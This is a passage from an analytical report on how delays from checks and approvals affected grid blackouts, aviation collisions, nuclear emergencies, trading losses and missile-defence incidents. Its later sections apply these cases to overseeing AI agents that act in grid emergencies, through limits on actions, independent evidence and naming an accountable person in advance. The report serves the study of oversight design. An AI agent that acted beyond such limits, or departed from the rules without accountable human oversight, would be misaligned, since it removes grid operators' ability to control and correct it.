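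The operator had buttons at his desk that could disconnect about a quarter of the load, or nearly 1,500 megawatts. Instead, he handled about a dozen calls in 11 minutes. He adjusted a transformer to reduce the flow on an overloaded tie to New Jersey, which pushed more power onto the other ties, including Line 80. He asked the pool to relieve Line 80 and then proposed switching it off, which would have moved its load onto lines that were already strained. The tapes suggest that he thought the northwestern tie was still connected. The pool's dispatcher knew it was not and seems to have assumed that the operator knew too.

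At about 9:07 the operator began briefing his supervisor, who was at home, by telephone. The call was useful at first. The operator said that the northwestern tie was in service but carrying no power, and the supervisor replied that something must be out. In less than a minute he had corrected a mistake that the operator had missed for 12 minutes. He also stopped the operator from switching off Line 80, which would have been harmful. It was then about 9:08, 11 minutes before the next line failed. FERC considered that ample time to prevent the failure, and said it should have been obvious that Con Edison needed to shed at least 500 megawatts.

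Neither man ordered load shedding during those 11 minutes. The operator read out line loadings and plant outputs while the supervisor tried to picture a changing grid he could not see. The supervisor asked for a 5% voltage reduction, which lowers demand slightly without disconnecting anyone. That would have saved about 150 megawatts when the shortfall was 1,200. The operator started it about four minutes later, after a second request, and needed another five minutes to work through the districts. During the call, his readings for Line 80 fell from 1,430 megawatts to 1,238, still more than 200 megawatts above the emergency rating. The pool and the Long Island utility tried to reach him but could not.

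The line that fed Line 80 from further north failed at 9:19:11. It had probably sagged into a tree, though investigators never found the place. A transformer tripped about 40 seconds later. At about 9:20 the supervisor finally ordered load shedding, but the operator did not try it for almost four minutes, and then the breakers did not respond. FERC concluded that the operator had probably turned a master switch the wrong way. The last large tie failed at 9:29:41, and by 9:36 the whole system was down. More than eight million people lost power, some of them for 25 hours.

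The 12 minutes on the telephone count as audit latency because the operator was explaining the situation and seeking a decision. Con Edison's procedures allowed operators to call a supervisor in an emergency but did not require it. He was required to correct the overload within five minutes, and he did not. The New York blackout therefore shows the harm in passing a decision up to someone who cannot see the screens, rather than the harm in following control-room rules.

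There was also little left to verify, because the operator and the pool could both read the overload on their instruments. Shedding the entire shortfall of 1,200 megawatts would have disconnected about a fifth of the load, while waiting put all of it at risk. Suppose the emergency had a 90% chance of being real, a missed action did five times as much harm as a false one, and the window averaged 23 minutes. With the error rates used earlier (s = 0.99 and f = 0.05), the act-or-check formula gives a maximum of about 16 seconds for a check. Even an error-free check would justify a delay of only about 31 seconds.

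Another approval that night took only a moment. Power was flowing through Long Island to Con Edison and overloading Long Island's connections. Long Island's operator told a pool dispatcher that he would have to open the tie to Con Edison. The dispatcher replied, "Go ahead, open it up; save your own system." The dispatcher could answer at once because he already knew the state of both grids, whereas Con Edison's supervisor had to learn it over the telephone. Con Edison lost 520 megawatts when the tie opened, but FERC judged the decision prudent given what the two men knew. Long Island could have given more help by opening its tie to New England instead, but only if Con Edison had shed at least 600 megawatts of load within a few minutes.

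The pool's senior dispatcher could not ask Long Island to shed load for Con Edison's benefit until Con Edison had shed load or reduced voltage itself, and this requirement did delay help. He ordered a voltage reduction at Con Edison at 9:09 and was then able to order one on Long Island, 13 minutes after the second lightning strike. But the requirement explains little of the outcome, because he could have given the first order sooner, and a 5% voltage reduction on Long Island could not have made up a shortfall of 1,200 megawatts.

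Training and equipment explain much more. FERC called the operator's failure to act the most important cause, but held Con Edison's management responsible for leaving him unprepared. His displays showed how much power each line carried but did not directly show whether a line was in service. The control for shedding load shared a master switch with another function. FERC recommended a simpler control that could disconnect large blocks of customers at once, though it acknowledged that someone would be more likely to trigger it by accident. FERC also wanted to stop operators from handing over a decision while any equipment was above its short-time emergency rating.

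Con Edison changed its operating practices after the blackout, and its grid survived a comparably severe storm on September 26. FERC took this as confirmation that poor operation, rather than a lack of facilities, had caused the July collapse. A single storm is limited evidence, especially because one of the changes was to import less power during thunderstorms, which made the operators' job easier.

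### North America, August 14, 2003

The 2003 blackout affected an area with about 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of load, according to the official *Interim Report* (2003). It began a few minutes after 4 p.m., but the grid in northern Ohio had been weakening for an hour.

FirstEnergy, the utility that served Cleveland and Akron, lost the alarm function of its control-room software at 2:14 p.m., and its operators did not realize this for more than an hour. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that three of the company's large lines sagged into trees and tripped between 3:05 and 3:41, although none was carrying more than its emergency rating. For much of that time the operators had not detected a need to act, so the delay was not audit latency.

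The Midwest's reliability coordinator, MISO, was supposed to monitor FirstEnergy's grid but could not make up for the missing alarms. Its computer model had out-of-date information about which lines were in service and gave no dependable results for most of the afternoon. At about 3:36 p.m., MISO telephoned FirstEnergy to discuss what would happen if a certain line failed, but that line had already tripped four minutes earlier.

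The clearest audit latency that day occurred between two other control rooms. At about 3:35 the neighboring utility American Electric Power asked its reliability coordinator, PJM, to prepare a 350-megawatt cut in scheduled power transfers to relieve an overloaded line. Such requests were usually for 25 to 50 megawatts, so the operators tried to confirm why this one was so large before carrying it out. Neither company knew that another line had just tripped, which would have explained the size of the request. The overloaded line failed about six minutes after the request.

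It was sensible to question a request so far outside the normal range. The operators could have settled the question quickly with an accurate model, so bad information caused much of the delay, even though the time was spent checking. The formal procedure for cutting transfers was also slow, and the task force recommended that operators stop relying on it once the grid has exceeded a safe operating limit.

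The fourth large line to fail, Sammis–Star, tripped 24 minutes after the third and set off the wider cascade. The task force estimated that shedding 1,500 megawatts of load around Cleveland and Akron before then would have prevented the blackout, but FirstEnergy shed none. That amount was about a fortieth of the load in the area that eventually went dark.

That estimate comes from a simulation by investigators who knew which lines were out. It shows that the grid could still have been saved, but not that the operators had enough information to make the decision. They would have had to black out part of two cities based on telephone calls that contradicted their own screens. Fear of blame could have made that even harder, and the task force later proposed legal protection for operators who shed load.

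### The US Southwest, September 8, 2011

The 2011 Pacific Southwest blackout unfolded in 11 minutes and left about 2.7 million customers without power, according to the *FERC/NERC Staff Report on the September 8, 2011 Blackout* (2012). A 500-kilovolt line tripped during maintenance work. Its power shifted to smaller lines, causing overloads and low voltage (Mirheydar, *September 8, 2011 Pacific Southwest Blackout*, 2012). The entire San Diego area lost power. NERC's *September 2011 Southwest Blackout Event* reports that some customers had no power for up to 12 hours and that sewage spills closed beaches.

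The event began because a technician skipped a step in a written switching procedure. A slower, more careful check at that point would have prevented the first failure, and there was no emergency that would have made the delay harmful.

Eleven minutes is long enough for operators to shed load if they know where to do it, but in this case they could not see enough of the neighboring grids. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC and NERC Release Report on the September 2011 Blackout* (2012), a law firm's summary, lists five failures behind the event, none of which is a requirement to seek approval or write a justification. The failures include planning studies that used outdated models of other companies' networks, a lack of real-time information about those networks, and a failure to study and coordinate the special protection systems.

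The company that ran the 500-kilovolt line also wrongly told other operators that the line would soon be back in service. No one could reconnect it quickly because its two ends were too far apart in phase (their alternating voltages no longer rose and fell closely enough together), and the company had no tool to measure the difference. Anyone who relied on the company's message had a reason to wait for the line to return.

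Operators had almost no time to act before two transformers in California's Coachella Valley tripped, about 40 seconds after the line did. The local utility had set the overload relays only slightly above the transformers' emergency rating. FERC and NERC criticized such settings because they disconnect equipment before operators have time to reduce its load. A higher setting or a longer delay would have let the transformers get hotter, but it would have given operators a chance to shed load first.

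### Spain and Portugal, April 28, 2025

Excessive voltage caused the 2025 blackout, the first of that kind in Europe. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) gives the findings of a 49-member panel drawn from grid operators and regulators. (ENTSO-E is the association of Europe's transmission operators.)

High-voltage lines tend to raise the voltage when they carry little power. Operators can lower it by connecting shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. Reactive power flows back and forth in an alternating-current system without doing useful work, and a surplus of it raises the voltage. In Spain, operators connected and disconnected the reactors manually.

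The voltage began to vary significantly at about 10:30 that morning. Later, the flow of power across the grid began to oscillate. Voltage was low during these episodes, so the operators disconnected reactors. They also took pre-authorised measures from a protocol that the French and Spanish grid operators had agreed in advance. The protocol measures damped the oscillations as intended, but they also reduced the load on the lines, which raised the voltage and moved the grid closer to a different danger.

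Connecting reactors helped stabilize the voltage until 12:32, when about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was in use. The operators could not connect the rest in time because manual switching required what ENTSO-E calls processing time. This could include noticing the change in voltage, choosing a reactor, checking how it would affect the voltage nearby, and sending the command. Only the checking and any approval would count as audit latency. The panel's diagram of causes combines these steps into one item, so the whole delay should not be attributed to a required check.

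The reactors are an example of how delay can harm a control loop. The operators had disconnected them when the voltage was low, and many were still disconnected when it was high. Automatic switching could have followed the voltage more closely, though a badly tuned controller might have kept connecting and disconnecting them as the voltage swung.

Once generators began to trip, the failure moved too fast for manual switching. The first large loss, of 355 megawatts near Granada, came at 12:32:57. The grid lost another 727 megawatts at 12:33:16 and 928 more a second later. At 12:33:19 Spain and Portugal began to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe, and at 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnected. Digital Substation, a trade publication, puts the complete blackout at 12:33:29.

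The disconnection came 24 seconds after the first large trip. Even an operator who needed no approval would have had little chance of working out the problem and connecting enough reactors in that time. The useful time for manual action was earlier, while the voltage was varying but the generators were still connected.

Faster switching might not have been enough, because the panel found that several causes had combined. Many renewable generators absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. Some conventional generators provided less voltage control than required and faced no financial penalty for it. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its main network, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left little margin below the voltage at which generators disconnected.

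### Relays and generators that disconnected wrongly

New York's operator was slow to respond to an overload that fast equipment had helped to create. After the first lightning strike in 1977, a backup relay allowed the breakers at one substation eight cycles, or about 0.13 seconds, to open. They opened correctly, but a design error delayed the confirming signal by a fraction of a second. The relay acted as if a breaker had stuck and wrongly disconnected a sound tie that had been carrying 427 megawatts.

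At the second strike, a bent contact made a relay disconnect W81, a sound line that would otherwise have shared the load with Line 80. An automatic pre-action check also kept the northwestern tie out of service. To protect the nuclear generator Indian Point 2 from a power surge, the check blocked a breaker from reconnecting if the phase difference across it was more than 20 degrees. The generator was already shut down because of a failed pump seal, but the check could not account for that or for the city's urgent need for the tie. Blocking the breaker may still have been right, because reconnecting at such an angle might have harmed other equipment.

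A prompt review of the relays' actions could have corrected at least one of these errors. W81 had no fault on it, yet nobody tried to reconnect it for almost 27 minutes. When Con Edison tried at 9:22:47, so much power rushed in that W81 tripped again. FERC thought an attempt before 9:19 might have succeeded and prevented the next failure. Relays have to act before people can check them, but people can review the action soon afterwards, while there is still time to reverse it.

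Even load shedding had a harmful side effect. When Con Edison lost its last ties, automatic equipment disconnected about 2,230 megawatts, or 37% of the load, and the frequency began to recover. But with so much load disconnected, the city's long underground cables supplied more reactive power than the grid could absorb, and the voltage rose by about 11.5% in some places. One large generator's voltage regulator responded so strongly that a protective relay treated the response as a fault and disconnected the generator, which was producing 844 megawatts. FERC concluded that the load shedding had worked correctly and that the frequency would apparently have returned to normal without the voltage problem.

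Automatic load shedding also failed to prevent the blackout in Spain and Portugal. It operated in both countries but could not stop a failure caused by high voltage. Disconnecting customers can raise the voltage further by reducing the load on the lines, so operators need a correct diagnosis to choose between a quick cut and a slow check. In New York, an early manual cut would probably have been safer than the automatic one, because it could have been smaller and the city would still have had connections to other grids to help steady the voltage.

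In 2003, an impedance relay tripped the Sammis–Star line because of heavy load at low voltage, although the line had no short circuit. The line was badly overloaded and might have failed anyway, but the trip removed whatever time remained for load shedding. Other relays then spread the cascade in the same way.

Protection systems disconnected generators in 2025 to shield them from high voltage, but ENTSO-E found that many of the settings differed from the applicable requirements or did not suit the needs of the grid. A setting that protects one generator can endanger the rest of the grid if many generators use it, because each generator that disconnects stops absorbing reactive power. In 2025, this raised the voltage further and caused more generators to trip. Many small units, such as household solar panels, also disconnected.

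Relays also misoperate on ordinary days. North American regulators track the misoperation rate, the number of misoperations divided by the total number of protection system operations. The *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025), from the regional reliability body ReliabilityFirst, warns that a misoperation can make an event significantly more severe. In the western grid, WECC counted 53 misoperations among 1,223 operations in the last quarter of 2025, a rate of 4.3%. Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration* reports that the rate in the region the Midwest Reliability Organization oversees was nearly 6% in 2024, the lowest in six years, and projects a similar rate for 2025.

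These rates differ from the false-alarm rate f in the act-or-check formula because they count relays that failed to trip or tripped too slowly, as well as relays that tripped when they should not have. The totals also leave out the many occasions when a relay correctly did nothing. Even so, the rates matter in a cascade, which involves many relay operations in a short time. If each operation had an independent 4.3% chance of being wrong, ten operations would include at least one error 36% of the time. The real chance could be higher, because a cascade produces voltages and currents that the engineers who chose the settings may not have expected.

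Relays act too fast for human approval, so people have to check them either before an event, through design reviews, inspections and tests, or after it. FERC found Con Edison's inspection and testing program well designed and generally well run, but the program still missed the bent contact and the delayed signal. FERC recommended testing related protective devices together, because a device that passes its own test can still fail when it depends on a signal from another.

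### Time available and time used

The table separates the time available from the time people used. Where a case had more than one relevant deadline, it gives each one.

| Case | Time available | Time used | What used it | Did a rule require it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 1977 | 5 minutes under company procedure; 23 minutes until the next line failed | About 28 minutes before the first attempt to shed load | Confusion about an open tie, a dozen telephone calls, briefing a supervisor, then starting load shedding late | No. The procedure permitted the call to the supervisor and required a correction within 5 minutes |
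| North America, 2003: relieving one overloaded line | About 6 minutes from the request to the line's failure | All of it | Confirming an unusually large request without knowing that another line had tripped | Partly. The request went through a formal procedure, but bad information prolonged the check |
| North America, 2003: shedding load in Ohio | 24 minutes between the third and fourth large line failures | All of it, with no load shed | Failed alarms, an out-of-date model and calls to establish what had happened | No such requirement was a main cause |
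| US Southwest, 2011 | 11 minutes in all; about 40 seconds before two transformers tripped | All of it | Poor information about neighboring grids and a false expectation that the first line would soon return | No such requirement was a main cause |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | About two hours from the first significant voltage variations; 24 seconds from the first large trip to disconnection | Manual switching was incomplete when the trips began | Processing time for connecting shunt reactors by hand | Switching was manual, but the share of the delay due to required checks is unclear |

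## Aviation, nuclear power, financial markets and air defence: how they separate checking from acting

In the 2025 blackout, Spain and Portugal lost their connection to the rest of Europe 24 seconds after the first large generator trip. Pilots of two airliners on a collision course may have no more time than that to react. Some emergencies at nuclear plants, stock exchanges and missile batteries are also over before anyone could write a justification for acting, so regulators in these fields have had to decide which checks must come before an action and which can wait until afterwards.

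### Commands that pilots obey without asking

Most airliners carry a collision avoidance system, usually TCAS II. It tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders, the radios that report altitude, and works independently of ground controllers. It first warns the crew to look for traffic. If the danger persists, it issues a spoken command such as "Climb" or "Descend".

The command comes 15 to 35 seconds before the two aircraft would be closest, with less warning at low altitude, according to *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024) from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The pilot has five seconds to begin the maneuver, and two and a half seconds to respond if the system later strengthens or reverses the command. The command takes precedence over any instruction from a controller, but a warning of a stall, wind shear or the ground takes precedence over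 the command. Pilots may also decline a command if following it would endanger the aircraft, or if they are certain that they see the other aircraft and that it poses no hazard.

Calling the controller before obeying the command would use up much of the time and add little information. The controller may have older altitude data than the aircraft, and doesn't know about the command until a pilot reports it. The FAA accepts that a crew may be unable to judge in real time whether a command is justified, and advises crews to obey even commands that seem unnecessary.

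The checks that remain are automatic. Before choosing a direction, the system looks for a message from the other aircraft's system and rules out any choice that would conflict with it. If both systems choose conflicting directions at the same moment, the aircraft with the higher transponder address switches direction. A newer version, ACAS Xa, bases part of its decision on a table that engineers computed in advance. It issues fewer commands than TCAS II for the same protection, so better design has reduced false actions without adding a step for the pilot.

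Everything else happens afterwards. The pilot tells the controller about the deviation as soon as practicable, and the controller must not then contradict the command. If obeying it was necessary to avert a substantial risk of collision, US rules also require a report to accident investigators. *Performance Assessment of Pilot*, from the airlines' trade association IATA, lists questions for the airline's own review, including whether the crew filed a report and whether it responded within the company's time limit.

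The theoretical argument about blame applies here too. The FAA warns that fear of later scrutiny could make a crew hesitate and lose the system's protection. Therefore, although the review still takes place, the FAA undertakes not to start enforcement action solely because of such an event, provided that the equipment was on, the crew had followed its clearances until then and the pilots had completed the training.

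### Two orders over Überlingen

On July 1, 2002, a Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people and a Boeing cargo aircraft carrying two collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing everyone on board both aircraft. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation bureau BFU, gives the sequence of events to the second.

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
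| 50 | Both collision avoidance systems warn of traffic |
| 43 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | The Boeing's system commands a descent and the Tupolev's a climb |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the climb command; the captain answers that the controller is guiding them down |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend |
| 22 | The Boeing's system commands a faster descent |
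| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent to the controller |
| 8 | The Tupolev's system commands a faster climb |

The Boeing's captain switched off the autopilot about two seconds after the command and was descending at the required rate 12 seconds later. He took 23 seconds to report it, because his copilot was away from his seat and the radio frequency was busy, and the controller did not notice the message. This did not delay the descent, since the captain didn't need permission. If he had needed it, nearly two-thirds of his 36 seconds would have passed before he could ask.

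The Tupolev's crew also responded quickly, but it followed the controller. BFU argues that clarifying the situation with a controller after the system gives a command would defeat the system's purpose. The controller was also a poor source of confirmation, since he told the crew that the other aircraft was ahead to the right when it was approaching from the left.

The accident is better evidence for a clear order of precedence than for speed. According to BFU, the controller's instruction would have prevented the collision if the collision avoidance systems had not reacted. Obeying both systems' commands would also have separated the aircraft. They collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed its system. The rules did not prevent this, since the Tupolev operator's manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions and international documents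 left the choice to the pilot's judgment. BFU recommended that pilots never maneuver against a system's command, and that aircraft send these commands to controllers automatically instead of relying on a radio call.

Much of the lost time came from staffing and maintenance rather than from either order. The controller was working alone at two workstations while his colleague rested, and maintenance had disabled his main telephone lines and a visual alert that would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision and tried to telephone him, but could not get through.

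### Breaking a rule first and explaining later

US law gives the pilot in command broad discretion in emergencies that, unlike a collision, have no standard remedy. *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*, in the online code of federal regulations (eCFR), allows a pilot facing an emergency that requires immediate action to deviate from any of the general flight rules to the extent necessary. The pilot must submit a written report only if the FAA asks for one. A pilot who deviates from a controller's clearance must also notify the controller as soon as possible and obtain a new clearance, according to the FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015).

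On January 15, 2009, an Airbus taking off from New York's LaGuardia airport hit a flock of geese and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The captain declared an emergency 22 seconds after the strike and then told the controller what he was doing. At 54 seconds, the controller offered him a runway, and he declined it. He landed on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes after the strike, and everyone aboard survived.

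Investigators later used a simulator to test whether he could have reached an airport. According to *Aircraft Accident Report*, by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), pilots who turned towards an airport at once landed safely in eight of 15 usable runs. In one run, a pilot who waited 35 seconds before turning, to allow for the time a real crew would need to recognize the problem and decide what to do, did not land safely.

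Atkins (2010), in *Emergency Landing Automation Aids*, used the flight's recorded data to test software that plans a glide to a runway. Each plan took less than a second to compute. Started four seconds after the aircraft's highest point, the software found a path to the runway with the best wind. At eight seconds, the best it found was a runway with a tailwind, and at 12 seconds, one with a crosswind and little margin. At 16 seconds it found none. Atkins gives the limit as about 16 seconds after the bird strike, but the calculation starts from the highest point. By the NTSB's timings, the aircraft reached that point about 19 seconds after the strike, so the last workable plan began about 31 seconds after the strike and the first failure came at about 35, which agrees with the simulator.

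A pilot with no rules to follow would still have to recognize the loss of thrust and choose where to land, so the 35 seconds are not audit latency. But they show how much a short delay can matter. If the captain had needed the controller's approval to return to LaGuardia, the chance to do so would probably have passed before they finished talking.

The same tests also show the limits of speed, since almost half of the immediate turns failed even though the simulator pilots knew what was coming. The captain told investigators that turning back would have been an "irrevocable choice", because if he fell short he would have had nowhere else to land. He gave up a chance of reaching a runway for an option he was confident would work. A controller that always picked the fastest available action would have no basis for that trade.

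The crew's checklist was a pre-authorised procedure that did not fit the conditions. Airbus had written it for engine failures above 20,000 feet, but the aircraft never got much above 3,000. The section on restarting the engines alone included three 30-second waits. The crew did not finish that section and never started the ones on gliding and ditching. The captain started the auxiliary power unit, a small generator in the tail, about ten seconds after the strike, although the checklist put that step near the end of the restart section.

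### Nuclear plants: no check to start protection

A nuclear reactor's fastest protection is to drop its control rods, which stop the chain reaction. The rods are usually in place within a few seconds of the signal, and designers do not rely on people to do this. Operators may act in the first minutes of an accident, but the safety case cannot depend on it, so automatic equipment must keep the plant safe during that period. In Germany the period is usually 30 minutes, while a US industry standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, sets shorter ones that depend on the event. The time-reliability curve from the nuclear handbook gives a 0.1% chance that a crew still hasn't diagnosed the problem after 30 minutes.

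Automatic protection still includes a check before it acts. Many reactors measure each important quantity, such as pressure, through four separate channels and shut down when any two indicate danger. Suppose each channel has a 1% chance of a false alarm and a 1% chance of missing a real emergency, and that the errors are independent. The system then has a 0.06% chance of shutting down falsely and a 0.0004% chance of missing a real emergency. Requiring two channels to agree makes both kinds of error rarer than with a single channel and adds almost no delay. A shared fault could still mislead several channels at once, as with the grid meters that read high together.

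In an emergency, a US regulation, 10 CFR 50.54(x), allows a nuclear plant to take an action that its licence forbids if the action is immediately needed to protect public health and safety and no adequate alternative within the licence is immediately apparent. Paragraph (y) requires a licensed senior operator to approve the action first. The plant must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission within an hour and file a written report within 60 days.

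This human approval can work in the middle of an emergency because the approver is close by. US rules require a senior operator in the control room whenever the reactor is running, so someone looking at the same instruments can approve the action in one sentence. Con Edison's supervisor in 1977 had only a telephone. The test for approval is also narrow, since the senior operator has to show only that the action is reasonable and that no permitted alternative is apparent, not that it is the best action possible.

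The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania shows how people can cause harm by interrupting a correct automatic response. The President's Commission on the accident found that a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The valve's indicator light showed only that the signal to close had been sent, not whether the valve had closed. The reactor shut down within seconds, and two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps automatically began adding water. About two and a half minutes later, an operator turned one pump off and reduced the flow from the other because a misleading water-level reading suggested that the system was too full. Part of the core melted. The commission concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the operators had left the pumps running.

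Training and instruments were the main problems, but the accident also suggests where to put a check. Starting the pumps needlessly would have done little harm, while stopping them too soon was dangerous. Plants later adopted procedures that require specific readings of temperature, pressure and water level before operators stop emergency cooling. The pumps keep running during the short time this check takes. A grid company could similarly let a protection scheme start without approval but require approval to switch it off.

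### Financial markets: checks before every order

An electronic trading firm can lose a profitable trade by being a few millionths of a second late. Before 2011, some US brokers let clients send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, bypassing the broker's risk checks. Clients wanted this partly because it was faster. A broker that added checks could lose customers to one that didn't, so every broker had a reason to leave the checks out.

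The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ended the practice with its market-access rule, 15c3-5, adopted in 2010. Brokers must now have automatic controls that reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, have a price or size out of range, or appear to be duplicates. These checks typically take some millionths of a second in ordinary software and less than one millionth on a dedicated chip. Nobody has to justify the order. Brokers set the limits in advance and must review their controls at least once a year.

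Knight Capital, one of the largest US stock traders, lost more than $460 million in 2012 because of a gap in those controls. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician failed to install new software on one of eight servers. When the market opened on August 1, 2012, old code on that server began sending orders without accounting for those already filled. In 45 minutes, Knight made more than four million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders. This left it owning about $3.5 billion of some shares and owing about $3.15 billion of others.

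Those positions grew by an average of about $148 million a minute. The account that received them had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to an automatic control. At the average rate, the account would have reached its limit in less than a second. Comparing the orders leaving the system with those coming in would also have detected the fault. Either check would have added almost no delay to an order.

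People could not make up for the missing check. The system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. During the crisis, the error was costing an average of $10 million a minute, so staff were under pressure to try something quickly. Without properly checking the repair, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused the same error on those servers.

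The market-access rule already applied to Knight but did not prevent its losses. The SEC fined the firm $12 million, the first penalty under the rule. The case is strong evidence for limits on total exposure, because a series of orders can be ruinous even if each one looks acceptable.

In 2012, the SEC required a consolidated audit trail to let regulators follow an order from its origin through every change, transfer and trade. Firms had to synchronize their clocks and submit their records by 8 a.m. on the next trading day, so orders never waited to be entered in the central record. The audit trail would have made Knight's losses easier to reconstruct, but it could not have stopped them.

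Checks are well suited to financial markets because rejecting a good order usually costs only a missed profit. That makes it easy to choose a system that fails closed, blocking any order the check cannot clear. The choice is harder for a power grid that is losing transmission lines.

### Air defence: both mistakes can kill

A ship's radar mounted 25 meters up can first detect a missile flying five meters above the sea when it is about 30 kilometers away. At 300 meters per second, the missile arrives in about 100 seconds, and at 850 in about 35. If an officer needs 15 seconds to approve each response, the ship can respond to at most six of the slower missiles or two of the faster ones before they arrive, ignoring the flight time of its own interceptors. An attacker can exploit this by firing ten at once, which military planners call a saturation attack. The threat of such attacks is the main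 argument for letting defensive weapons fire without individual approval.

The danger of that approach became clear in Iraq on March 23, 2003, when a US Army Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission, killing both crew members. According to the British military's accident summary, the system classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar and got no reply to its request for electronic identification. The battery's crew, believing it was the target, had about a minute to decide whether to fire. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

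Both more time and better information would have helped. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived, so its crew could not see its headquarters' wider picture of the airspace. A link to that picture would have provided an independent check in seconds. Training also mattered, because it had concentrated on recognizing threats rather than false alarms.

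The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, later pointed out that real targets had been rare. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions during the campaign, while Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. If the system had wrongly flagged one mission in a thousand, it would have produced 41 false alarms, and fewer than one alarm in five would have been real. The board described Patriot's operation as largely automatic and recommended giving its operators more involvement and control.

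Adding a human step did not reliably solve the problem. As Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018), the Army responded to the early accidents by keeping launchers on standby, so that they could not fire until someone made them ready. On April 2, a battery detected what looked like a ballistic missile, and a commander ordered the launchers to be made ready. The commander meant only to prepare for a decision about whether to fire, but the system was still in automatic mode and fired at once. It destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

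The 2023 version of US Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts certain supervised systems that defend crewed bases, ships and vehicles against time-critical or saturation attacks, provided that they do not select people as targets. These systems operate in veto mode, so the operator must be able to intervene and stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The directive's testing and training requirements provide much of the assurance that individual approval would otherwise provide.

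Public statements about human control are less precise. Catherine Thorbecke recounts in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. That month, Voice of America reported that the leaders had agreed, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained that agreement. "Involved" could mean approving each shot, being able to stop the system, or setting its rules months before. An officer supervising a Patriot battery in automatic mode could arguably meet the requirement, so the reported agreement does not specify how much time a person must have.

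### Which checks survive a short deadline

| Field | Time budget | Before the action | After the action | Cost of blocking a needed action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision | 15 to 35 seconds | Automatic coordination between aircraft | Call to the controller, reports and airline review | A collision |
| Reactor shutdown | Seconds | Agreement between measuring channels | Reports and investigation | Possible damage to the core |
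| Departure from a nuclear licence | As short as the emergency requires | Approval by a senior operator on the spot | Notice within an hour, report within 60 days | Possible harm to the public |
| Stock order | Millionths of a second | Limits on price, size and exposure | Audit trail and annual review of controls | Usually a missed profit |
| Missile defence | About half a minute to two minutes | Automatic classification and identification, sometimes with human approval | Investigation | Deaths among the defenders |

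In the fastest cases, the checks that remain are those a machine can make from data it already has, such as whether two channels agree, whether the other aircraft has chosen to climb, or whether an order is above the limit. Open-ended justification has moved to design reviews, tests and training beforehand, or to reports afterwards. Human approval remains where there is somewhat more time and the approver is already informed.

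This pattern does not prove that the arrangement is the best one. The events in this section are famous because something went wrong or nearly did, so they provide little evidence of how often each arrangement works. The fields also adopted it for different reasons, including competition in the markets and the threat of saturation attacks in defence. Still, the same division appears under different regulators, and the investigations generally led to better automatic checks and clearer priorities rather than longer explanations before acting.

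### When nobody can list the choices in advance

A collision avoidance system issues one of about a dozen vertical commands, and a reactor protection system mostly determines whether to shut the reactor down. Engineers can test these responses in advance. An AI agent that can combine switching, generation changes and load shedding has far too many possible plans for engineers to test them all.

The market-access rule suggests a partial answer. Nobody can list every possible stock order either, but software can limit the damage each one can do. A grid company could limit how many megawatts an agent may disconnect at once and how many in total over an hour. Knight's losses show why it would need both limits. If the only limit were 100 megawatts per action, an agent could still disconnect 1,000 megawatts in ten steps.

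Such limits work when harm increases with something software can easily measure. This is roughly true of load shedding but not of line switching, because opening a line that carries 50 megawatts could be harmless one day and start a cascade another, depending on which other lines are out. A check on switching therefore has to simulate the result, which takes longer and may itself use outdated information. The check can still be narrow and automatic if it tests only whether any line or voltage would exceed its limit.

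Limits on an action also can't correct a wrong diagnosis. The Patriot that shot down the Tornado launched an ordinary interceptor, so a limit on the size of its response would not have helped. An agent that mistakes a faulty meter for an overload could likewise choose a permitted action for a false reason. Independent evidence is a better defense here than a longer explanation, because an agent can explain itself coherently from the same bad reading.

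When the choices are open-ended, as they were over New York in 2009, the rules described here do not require a check on the decision. They give authority to a trained, licensed person, who may have to explain the decision later. US law does not require that person to share the danger, although this is one possible reason to trust a pilot. eCFR's *§ 107.21 In-flight emergency* gives the same authority to people who fly drones from the ground, and it still requires a designated remote pilot to report the deviation if the FAA asks. If an AI agent departed from the rules in a grid emergency, someone would have to decide beforehand which person was accountable, and that person might learn of the agent's decision only after it had acted.

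## What grid rules and AI law require before and after an action

Few, if any, laws require grid operators to collect approvals before acting in an emergency. The main North American reliability standards oblige companies to act, limit how long some problems may last and require proof afterwards. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee and stop high-risk AI, but not that they approve each action. Its duties for AI in electricity supply don't apply until December 2027. The rules do cause some delay, mostly the few seconds it takes to repeat what was said, but one condition can hold up help from a neighboring grid for much longer.

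### A duty to act, with a deadline

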